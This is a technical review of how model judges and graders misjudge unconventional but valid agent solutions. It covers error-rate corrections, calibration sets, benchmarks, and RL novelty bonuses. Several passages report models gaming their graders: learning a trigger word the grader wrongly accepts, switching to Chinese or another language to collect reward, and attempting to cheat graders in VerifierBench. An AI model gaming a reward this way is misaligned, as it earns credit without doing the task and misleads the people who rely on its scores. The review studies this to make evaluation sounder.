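Once a judge's error rates are known, evaluators can estimate how many of an agent's solutions are really valid from how many the judge passes. The formula is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposed it for model judges. It uses four quantities:

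- The true rate is the share of the agent's solutions that are valid.
- The observed pass rate is the share that the judge accepts.
- Sensitivity is the share of valid solutions that the judge accepts, or 1 minus the false rejection rate.
- Specificity is the share of invalid solutions that the judge rejects, or 1 minus the false acceptance rate.

The correction rearranges the equation behind the Singapore study's regression:

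true rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Evaluators estimate a judge's sensitivity by counting its correct verdicts on the valid items in the calibration set, and its specificity by counting its correct verdicts on the invalid items (*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, 2026).

Like that regression, the correction goes wrong when a judge is biased against unconventional solutions and two agents differ in how often they use them. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of valid conventional solutions and 60% of valid unconventional ones, and rejects 90% of invalid solutions of either type. Suppose also that two agents each succeed on 70% of tasks, but one uses unconventional solutions more often.

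| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Unconventional share of its valid solutions | 20% | 50% |
| Judge's sensitivity on its work | 0.88 | 0.775 |
| Observed pass rate | 64.6% | 57.25% |
| Corrected with A's sensitivity (0.88) | 70% | 60.6% |
| Corrected with its own sensitivity | 70% | 70% |

For agent A, the judge's sensitivity is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.88. The judge passes 0.7 × 0.88 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 64.6% of A's work, and the correction gives (0.646 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.88 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.546 / 0.78 = 70%. Applying the same error rates to agent B gives 0.4725 / 0.78, or about 61%. The two agents are equally good, but B's corrected score is more than nine points lower. The correction makes the comparison worse, since B was only about seven points behind in the raw verdicts and dividing by 0.78 enlarges any gap the bias creates.

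In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a much larger error of this kind in real data. Two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions from a standard test, and Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. Both judges were far worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and their raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Correcting the verdicts with one shared set of error rates widened those gaps to 33.0 and 21.8 points. The confidence intervals excluded the true difference, so a reader would have had no hint that the sign was wrong.

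### Separate error rates for separate types

Evaluators can avoid mis-scoring agent B by sorting its solutions by type and correcting the number of passes in each type with the judge's error rates for that type. Suppose B submits 100 solutions, 45 conventional and 55 unconventional, and 35 of each type are valid. On average the judge passes 34.25 of the conventional solutions and 23 of the unconventional ones.

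- Conventional: (34.25/45 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.9 − 1) = 77.8%, or 35 of 45.
- Unconventional: (23/55 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.9 − 1) = 63.6%, or 35 of 55.

Together these give the true total of 70. This method requires someone to classify all 100 solutions by method, but not to judge whether they are valid. The estimate for unconventional work is less reliable because dividing by its denominator of 0.5 doubles any error in the observed pass rate. In practice, specificity may also differ between the types, which is another reason to include invalid unconventional solutions.

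A second approach is to label a random sample of each agent's own work. Fiedler recommends PPI++, which takes the share of the sample that people judged valid and adjusts it based on the difference between the judge's pass rates on all the agent's work and on the sample. A random sample contains roughly the agent's own mix of methods, so nobody has to classify them. In the biology comparison, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but made its lead about three times too large. The Rogan–Gladen formula with separate error rates for each model did no better. With one judge, its interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. No formula can compensate for judges that are barely better than guessing, as both were on Gemma's answers.

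Evaluators who want to correct an agent's score and also measure bias need a random sample for the first and a set deliberately enriched with unconventional solutions for the second. Many will be tempted to skip the extra labelling. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to classify pairs of items from different reviews of a scientific paper as similar or dissimilar. The model was right on 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, and the paper used those rates to correct the model's verdicts on 65,704 pairs. Some of these pairs came from two human reviewers, but the labelled set contained no pairs of that kind. The paper calls it plausible but untested that the rates apply to them too. Agent B is an example of what can go wrong when rates from one set don't apply to another.

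### How many solutions are enough

If a judge accepts 30 of 50 valid unconventional solutions, its sensitivity is 60%, give or take 14 points. With 200 solutions, the margin falls to about 7 points, which is small enough to detect the 35-point bias in the example. An 80% chance of detecting a 5-point bias, say 95% against 90%, would require about 430 solutions of each type, though matching the solutions in pairs can reduce that number. As in Datacurve's comparison of tests, ten solutions to one task provide less information than ten solutions to different tasks.

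Having few invalid solutions distorts the correction even more. The audit of recommended items had only three labelled out-of-catalogue items for one dataset, and three of its four corrected rates were below zero. With three items, measured specificity can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. One mistake lowers it to 67%, and any observed pass rate under 33% then gives a negative corrected rate.

The correction also fails when the judge gives every item the same verdict. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that monitored transaction agents and flagged nothing in a batch where people confirmed 23 defects. The formula returned an estimate of zero or less. The paper suggests labelling about 200 items to measure such a judge's error rates properly.

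Sampling accepted and rejected runs separately gets more information from each label, but calculating the false-negative rate, the share of valid runs that the judge rejects, then requires knowing how often the judge accepts runs. In *CUA-Universe* (2026), a training and test environment for computer-use agents, three people re-scored 480 runs that the judge had accepted and 480 that it had rejected, without seeing its scores. They found that 475 of the accepted runs and 25 of the rejected runs were full successes. The paper reports the latter proportion, 5.2%, as a false-negative rate, but it is the share of rejected runs that were valid. With these counts, the false-negative rate is about 5% if the judge accepts half of all runs, but 17% if it accepts a fifth.

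### Sets that already exist

None of the agent test sets below matches the proposal. Several have expert labels, and one includes both valid alternatives and invalid work, but none rates how unconventional a solution is.

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù and Kazemnejad, 2025) has the broadest human labels. It contains 1,302 runs by four models on five web benchmarks, each reviewed by an expert for success, side effects and repetitiveness. These labels are enough to calculate a judge's overall false rejection rate, but they can't show whether the rejected runs used unusual methods, because repetitiveness is a different quality. Some of the labels are also doubtful. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that an expert rechecked 30 apparently successful runs and found that 8 had failed. In one, the agent had to find a desktop screenshot but chose a mobile one.

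In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) had model judges check customer service and data analysis runs for errors, one step at a time. Three data scientists then assessed 1,131 of the judges' objections and found that in 287 of them (25%), the judge should not have flagged the step. This share was 41% for one judge at low reasoning effort and 16% for the same judge at high effort.

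Nobody labelled the runs in which the judges found no fault, so *Counsel* can't be used to calculate a false rejection rate. *Counsel* also instructed the judges to flag any step that was "inefficeint [sic] or unnecessary", so a roundabout route counted as an error even if it worked. The 287 mistaken objections are still a good place to look for valid work that judges misunderstand.

*VerifierBench* comes closest to the proposal. Its 222 tasks come with 222 reference solutions, 840 cosmetic variants of valid solutions, and 504 valid alternatives that use a different implementation or path. It also includes 2,629 ordinary errors and 798 attempts to cheat the grader. Yin and colleagues use these cases to test grading scripts written by models, including what share of the valid solutions the scripts accept. The same cases could also be used to test judges that read work.

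| Model that wrote the scripts | Reference | Cosmetic variants | Valid alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 69% | 68% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68% | 69% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 53% | 55% | 58% |

Most of the apparent 13-point bias against alternatives in GPT-6 Astra's scripts probably isn't bias. About 93% of their rejections of valid solutions came from scripts that rejected every case for their task, including the reference. The other scripts rejected only roughly 40 valid solutions. Even if all 40 were alternatives, they would account for only 8 of the 13 points. The rest must come from alternatives being more common on tasks where the script rejected every case. A matched comparison within each task would have removed this problem.

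Some of the broken scripts rejected solutions because of an unexpected but permitted step. In one banking task, the script's list of allowed tools omitted a harmless query about past disputes, so the script failed all nine valid solutions, each of which included that query. The model had tried its script on its own solution, but that solution didn't use the query, and the trial never reached a passing verdict.

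*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,062 proofs by language models for 1,010 math competition problems. Thirteen judges with olympiad backgrounds marked each proof correct or incorrect, but could abstain if a proof was too complex or convoluted. Letting them abstain is sensible for accurate labels, but a judge would be tempted to skip a bizarre proof that works, so the corpus may underrepresent such proofs.

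Two people graded about a tenth of the corpus and agreed 90.4% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, each person errs on about 5% of proofs. About 43% of the proofs are labelled correct, and at that error rate roughly 7% of those are invalid, so a perfect judge would appear to reject roughly 7% of valid proofs. If people find unusual proofs harder to grade, labelling mistakes alone could produce a measured bias of a few points.

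The corpus could still become a useful test of bias. It has roughly 2,200 proofs labelled correct, often several per problem, and official solutions for many of the problems. Somebody would have to rate how far each proof departs from the official solution and recheck the strangest ones. The alternatives in *VerifierBench* need a similar rating. Either job would be much less work than building a set from scratch.

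### Correct verdicts for wrong reasons

A judge can reject an invalid unconventional solution just because it looks odd, which raises its measured specificity even though it never found the error. *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?* measured how much this kind of accident can inflate a score. In its Task Verification Bench, agents search original benchmark tasks for faults that the benchmark authors later acknowledged in updated versions. Counting any flag on a faulty task as a detection overstated recall, the share of faults found, by up to 54 percentage points compared with requiring the agent to name the right fault. Under the stricter requirement, GPT-5.4 found between 35% and 60% of the faults.

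*Counsel* reports evidence of the same problem in judges of agents. Of the 844 objections that pointed to a real error, 289 (34%) gave a wrong or inadequate reason. A calibration set should therefore record what is wrong with each invalid solution, and evaluators should check whether the judge finds it. The judge's stated reason is just as useful on valid solutions. If a judge rejects typed commands because "the agent never opened the settings menu", the evaluator knows which instruction to change.

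### Ageing and training

A calibration set goes out of date as agents improve. OpenAI reports that the best pass rate on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Solutions collected at the start of such a period come from much weaker agents, and a method that was rare then may be the usual one by the end. Evaluators need to add recent solutions and rate the old ones again.

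The correct verdict on a solution can also change over time. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) reports defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and identifies changes in outside software after release as one source of such defects. An unusual solution that relied on an old version of a program may no longer work. Saving the software with the solution and periodically rerunning the validity checks helps keep the labels correct.

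Training a judge on the set gives it the examples of valid unconventional work that it lacks. Dekoninck and colleagues trained a small model on part of their corpus, and its accuracy on held-back proofs rose from 71% to 84%. They warn that the result may be inflated, since the training and test proofs came from the same distribution. The improvement was smaller on proofs from other sources. Training can therefore help, but testing the judge on held-back proofs from the same set overstates how much.

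Rewriting a prompt until the judge does well on the set has a similar effect. *ScopeBench* had people label another 100 runs blind, because its existing labelled runs had been available while its judge was being developed. For unconventional work, the held-back portion should contain whole methods that the judge's developers have never seen. A judge that has learned to accept typed commands in Chrome may still reject another unfamiliar method, and testing it on more typed commands would not reveal this.

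## Training experiments that reward rare correct solutions

A novelty bonus changes what the agent learns by adding reward for correct solutions that differ from the rest, without changing the grader. Researchers designed these bonuses to keep training from narrowing a model's range of methods, not to correct for a biased grader, so their experiments don't measure how many wrongly rejected solutions a bonus recovers.

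### How training narrows the range of methods

Most of this research builds on an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model makes a group of attempts at each problem, often eight, and the grader gives each one a reward, usually 1 or 0. The algorithm then calculates an advantage for each attempt:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

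*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) shows that the formula can lose correct methods even though it treats them all alike. If a model uses two equally good methods equally often, one group may still happen to contain three correct attempts by the first and one by the second. The update then strengthens the first method more, so the next group will probably contain more of it. These chance differences favour neither method on average, but nothing restores an even mix, so the model eventually uses only a few methods. Biologists call the same process genetic drift. A biased grader adds consistent pressure against unconventional methods.

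Ordinary training can also suppress habits that help a model find new methods. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) trained a model on logic puzzles, then labelled each step of its reasoning on hard maths problems. Reinforcement learning made the model try 70% fewer tentative ideas and backtrack 80% less often.

Researchers usually look for narrowing by comparing pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct, with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, both scores are 50%. A model with a 50% chance of solving each problem on any attempt also has a pass@1 of 50%, but its pass@8 is 99.6% (1 − 0.5⁸). A high pass@k doesn't prove that a model uses different methods, though, because eight attempts by one method may differ only in where the errors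 occur.

### Giving common strategies less weight

In *Rewarding the Rare*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a second model sort each group of attempts by overall strategy, ignoring differences in wording or algebra. Their method, Uniqueness-Aware RL, then adjusts each attempt's advantage:

new advantage = GRPO advantage / f^α

Here f is the number of attempts in the group that use the same strategy, correct or not. The setting α ranges from 0, which gives ordinary GRPO, to 1, which has the strongest effect.

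Suppose a model makes eight attempts to solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0, and five are correct. The group's average reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so a correct attempt has a GRPO advantage of (1 − 0.625) / 0.484 = 0.77. With α at 1, the group looks like this.

| Attempts | f | GRPO advantage | Uniqueness-Aware advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four correct, by the quadratic formula | 6 | +0.77 | +0.13 |
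| Two wrong, by the quadratic formula | 6 | −1.29 | −0.22 |
| One correct, by factoring | 1 | +0.77 | +0.77 |
| One wrong, read off a rough graph | 1 | −1.29 | −1.29 |

The factoring attempt receives the same advantage as it would under GRPO. It gains only relative to common correct attempts, whose advantages the formula shrinks. The formula also shrinks the penalty for common mistakes but leaves the penalty for rare ones unchanged.

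That is a problem when the grader makes the mistake. If it wrongly rejects the factoring solution, four of the eight attempts pass and factoring gets −1.00, compared with −0.17 for an incorrect use of the quadratic formula. If the grader accepts factoring 60% of the time and the other verdicts stay the same, factoring's average advantage is 0.6 × 0.77 − 0.4 × 1.00, or about +0.06, instead of the +0.77 it gets when always accepted. Below an acceptance rate of about 56%, the average is negative and training steers the model away from a rare but valid method.

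The result also depends on the model that sorts the attempts. If it groups factoring with the quadratic formula, factoring's advantage drops from 0.77 to 0.11. If it treats every small difference in algebra as a new strategy, all attempts keep their full weight and the method becomes equivalent to GRPO. Hu, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their sorting model can make such mistakes.

The experiments covered three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, all trained on maths and some also on physics and medical diagnosis. Results are given as the area under the pass@k curve, on a scale from 0 to 1. For Qwen2.5-7B on AIME, an American maths competition, the area up to 64 attempts was 0.131 before reinforcement learning, 0.116 after GRPO and 0.160 after Uniqueness-Aware RL. GRPO therefore made the model worse at finding a correct answer in many attempts, while Uniqueness-Aware RL made it better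 than it was before reinforcement learning. In medicine, Uniqueness-Aware RL scored only slightly higher than GRPO (0.564 against 0.560). On the maths questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, its lead over the model before reinforcement learning had disappeared by 256 attempts.

The team also checked directly whether the model used more methods. For each of 20 AIME problems, they collected several human solutions and counted how many of those methods appeared among the model's correct answers in 32 attempts. The trained model covered more methods than the original on four problems and the same number on the other 16. On one geometry problem, it found all five human methods, while the original found two. This is better evidence of variety than pass@k, but the gain came from only four problems, and the trained model was compared with the original, not with one trained by GRPO.

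### Bonuses that only accepted attempts can earn

Darling, a method from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, multiplies two scores:

reward = quality × difference

The difference score is the share of the other attempts in the group that a trained classifier labels as different in meaning. In the quadratic example, factoring would earn 1, each correct use of the formula 2/7 (about 0.29), and wrong answers 0. A wrongly rejected rare solution therefore loses its reward but is penalized no more heavily than a wrongly rejected common one.

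The clearest results come from general requests and creative writing. Llama-3.1-8B was trained on 10,000 prompts from real users, with a reward model scoring quality. GRPO cut the average number of distinct answers per prompt on a novelty test from 5.28 to 2.08, while Darling left it at 5.49. Darling also won 55.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4o judges answer quality, against 48.7% for GRPO, so the variety did not lower quality.

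Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, add a bonus for correct attempts after GRPO has calculated the advantages:

advantage = GRPO advantage + γ × (1 − similarity to the closest other attempt)

The similarity score compares numerical summaries of the texts, including stored answers from earlier in training. Adding the bonus at the end keeps it from altering the group average. It also lets the model learn to prefer the less repetitive attempts when all eight in a group are correct, a case in which GRPO alone provides no training signal.

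Too large a bonus gave worse results than no bonus. The model's average pass@1 was 52.0% with γ at 1 but fell to 41.6% with γ at 5, compared with 47.1% for GRPO without a bonus. ExTra also restarts failed problems from a promising partial solution, but the novelty bonus alone produced most of the improvement.

Maniparambil and colleagues reward correct reasoning that would have surprised an earlier version of the model. They keep a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning and find the 100 tokens (words or parts of words) in each attempt to which the copy gave the lowest probability. The novelty score s averages their surprise, measured as −log(probability). The reward for a correct attempt is then

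reward = ordinary reward + 0.1 × z

where z is the number of standard deviations by which s exceeds the average for correct attempts at the same problem, capped at 2 in either direction.

The frozen copy keeps the definition of "surprising" from shifting during training, as it would if the current model supplied the probabilities. But a method with low probability under the frozen copy can keep earning the bonus even after the new model uses it most of the time, so the bonus could replace one overused method with another.

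These are the results of the three methods in mathematics, each compared with the same model trained without a bonus.

| Method and model | Test | Pass@1 | Pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darling, Qwen3-4B | Four sets of competition problems | 23.4% → 26.9% | 53.4% → 61.0% (k = 128) |
| ExTra, Qwen3-1.7B | Six maths benchmarks | 47.1% → 52.0% | 66.4% → 73.2% (k = 16) |
| Surprise bonus, OLMo3-7B | OlymMATH-Hard | 2.8% → 3.2% | 29.0% → 36.0% (k = 32) |

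ExTra's gains were smaller on a second model, Nemotron-1.5B, at 1.0 points for pass@1 and 2.6 for pass@16. The last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the OlymMATH-Hard results cover only 100 problems. The model trained with the surprise bonus solved 16 problems that the ordinarily trained model missed, and the reverse happened on 9. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 23% of the time.

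The surprise bonus also lowered accuracy on two of the four puzzle types used in training, though it raised accuracy on the other two. Accuracy on Bridges was 46.0% with the bonus and 79.5% without it, and accuracy on another type fell by ten points. Maniparambil and colleagues attribute the maths gain to the return of tentative ideas and backtracking. This can only be part of the explanation, since just 3 of the 24 successful attempts on the 16 newly solved problems contained the patterns they looked for.

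### How large a bonus would offset a biased grader

Suppose a grader accepts 95% of valid conventional solutions and 60% of valid unconventional ones, and every accepted solution earns 1. If an accepted unconventional solution earns an extra b, the two kinds earn the same on average when

0.60 × (1 + b) = 0.95

This gives b = 0.95 / 0.60 − 1, or about 58%. At an acceptance rate of 30%, the bonus would have to be about 217%. A method that the grader always rejects never receives the bonus, so no bonus can help it. The calculation ignores group normalisation, which changes how rewards turn into advantages.

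Choosing the right bonus requires both acceptance rates, which evaluators can measure with a calibration set. The bonuses above depend on how rare or surprising a solution is, not on these rates, so they would match the grader's bias only by chance.

Even so, a bonus that grows as a method becomes rarer could keep the method in use. Suppose an agent has two methods that always work, and a share q of a large group of attempts uses the unconventional one. Darling's formula counts only attempts by the other method as different, so the average reward is 0.60 × (1 − q) for an unconventional attempt and 0.95 × q for a conventional one. These are equal when q is about 0.39. Below that share, the unconventional method would earn more than the conventional one, so the agent would use it more often. An unbiased grader with the same bonus would produce an even split, and the biased grader without the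 bonus would eliminate the unconventional method.

That result is encouraging for Darling, but it is only arithmetic and involves two methods that the classifier never confuses. None of the four teams deliberately trained with a grader that was harsher on unconventional work.

### Superficial variety and unusual wrong answers

A model rewarded for being different may find the easiest way to be different. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested a version of Darling that measured difference by counting short sequences of text that appeared in no other attempt. In maths, its pass@1 was 22.5%, slightly below GRPO's 23.4%. The model often got the bonus by switching to another language or commenting on how hard the problem was. A bonus like this would also reward a programming agent for renaming its functions.

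Hu, Jia and colleagues found a milder version of the problem. When ExTra counted text sequences instead of comparing meaning, pass@1 was only a point lower, but pass@16 fell from 73.2% to 68.2%. Comparing meaning was slower, adding about 200 seconds to each training step, while counting sequences added about 37.

A bonus restricted to correct attempts in practice goes to attempts that the grader accepts. In the quadratic example, suppose the grader accepts the wrong answer read off the graph. Six attempts now pass, and Uniqueness-Aware RL gives the wrong answer an advantage of +0.58, compared with +0.10 for each correct use of the formula. Tricks that fool a grader tend to be rare when they first appear in a model's attempts, which is when a rarity bonus is largest.

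A model can learn to exploit a faulty grader even without a novelty bonus. *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of faulty graders, concludes that the damage depends less on how often a grader errs than on whether the model can learn to trigger the error. In one controlled test, a grader wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and the model's real accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. A novelty bonus might lead the model to learn such an unreliable trigger, so anyone adding a bonus should first check which unusual but wrong solutions the grader accepts.

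### Training that corrects false rejections

A more direct remedy is to recheck the grader's rejections during training. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *TinyV* for maths problems graded by Prime Verifier, a program that compares a model's final answer with a reference. They first had two language models re-examine 226,000 answers that the program had rejected. Both models judged 87,000 of them (38.5%) correct, and a manual check of 200 of those found one error. Most of the wrongly rejected answers differed trivially from the reference, in language, formatting or notation, and were not inventive solutions.

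False rejections also wasted training data. Early in training, the program rejected every attempt on about 50% of the problems, while the language models rejected every attempt on only 35%. So about 15% of the problems had at least one correct attempt that the program rejected, and GRPO learned nothing from these problems because every reward was 0.

TinyV is a small model that rechecks only the answers that Prime Verifier rejects, which adds about 6% overhead to training. It raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B on four benchmarks from 51.8% to 54.5%. Nearly all of that gain came from one benchmark, which Xu and colleagues built from problems whose answers are hard to check. The score on that benchmark rose from 58.6% to 68.7%, while the average gain on the other three was only about 0.2 points. A second model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained about 1.6 points on those three.

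The gains may be small partly because Prime Verifier graded the other three benchmarks, so a model that had learned to give correct answers in unfamiliar formats could still lose marks for them. On the other hand, the team chose training problems on which false rejections were known to occur, which favours TinyV. *Checking the Checkers* also points out that nobody reported how many wrong answers TinyV accepts.

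Another approach keeps the grader's verdicts and adjusts the training update for the grader's error rate. One version in the same review estimates the false rejection rate by sending about a tenth of the rejections to a small model. It raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 when researchers introduced false rejections that depended on an answer's format, but by only 1.2 to 2.8 points with real graders. The correction applies one error rate to every kind of valid answer, so it can't remove a bias against unconventional work. A shared error rate gave agent B too low a score for the same reason.

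Models sometimes learn on their own to work around a faulty grader. The review describes one that began answering in Chinese because its grader rejected correct answers in English. Switching languages recovers the reward, but the model has adapted to the grader without getting better at maths.

### Variety from uncertainty about the reward

*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) argues against using a bonus for variety, mainly because it can rank a worse model above a better one. Under Darling's formula, a model that always gives the right answer by the same method gets nothing, because no attempt differs from the others. A model that is right half the time and wrong in a single different way the other half gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Darling improved accuracy in practice, so this flaw evidently didn't dominate its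 training, but the formula doesn't prevent it.

Their alternative, ROSA, starts from the fact that developers are often unsure what deserves a reward. It uses several possible reward functions, each with a probability. For each one, it takes the best reward that any of n attempts earns, and then averages the results:

score = average over reward functions of (highest reward among n attempts)

For example, suppose the policy in the disputed airline booking is equally likely to require a refusal or to allow the cabin upgrade. An agent that always refuses or always upgrades is right under only one reading, so it scores 0.5. Ordinary training would not favor a mixture of the two. But if the agent makes two attempts and chooses at random each time, it has a 75% chance of including the right action under either reading, so it scores 0.75 under ROSA. If the readings had probabilities of 70% and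 30%, the best agent making two attempts would refuse 70% of the time.

This makes sense when someone can choose among the attempts afterwards, as with competing drafts or research ideas. It makes less sense for the airline, which has to give each customer a single answer and would probably want to treat all its customers alike.

ROSA can also treat each judge on a panel as a possible reward function. A solution that only one judge accepts still earns some reward, provided no other attempt satisfies that judge. This resembles the golden ticket in grant review and has a similar drawback. If six of eight judges favour the right answer and the other two each favour a different wrong one, the best policy for two attempts gives the right answer about 85% of the time and each wrong answer about 8%.

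GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by training a small model, Gemma 2B, on maths problems with eight simulated judges, of which six, three or one had the right answer. ROSA was more robust to the faulty judges than ordinary training and two methods that lower the reward when judges disagree. It also had a higher pass@k on new competition problems. But ROSA does not help with an unfamiliar solution that none of the judges recognises.

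### No tests on agents

The four novelty-bonus experiments covered maths, physics, medical diagnosis, logic puzzles, general requests and creative writing. None trained an agent that uses tools over many steps. Researchers have tested the corrections for false rejections mainly on maths. *Checking the Checkers*, whose search ran to September 2026, found audits of the graders used for agents but no experiments on how those graders' errors affect training. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, so even the maths results may not carry over to other models.

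Some parts of the problem would be easier with agents, because a program could use the execution trace to tell typed commands from menu clicks more reliably than a model can tell two proof strategies apart. However, each attempt takes more compute, and on hard tasks a group of eight attempts may contain no successes, in which case a bonus for correct work would have no effect.

A useful experiment would train the same agent with an accurate grader and with one set to reject 40% of the valid solutions that use a chosen method, each with and without a novelty bonus. An accurate grader would then score all four agents. Comparing how often they still use the chosen method and how many wrong solutions they produce would show how much of the decline in the method's use the bonus prevents and how many errors it adds.
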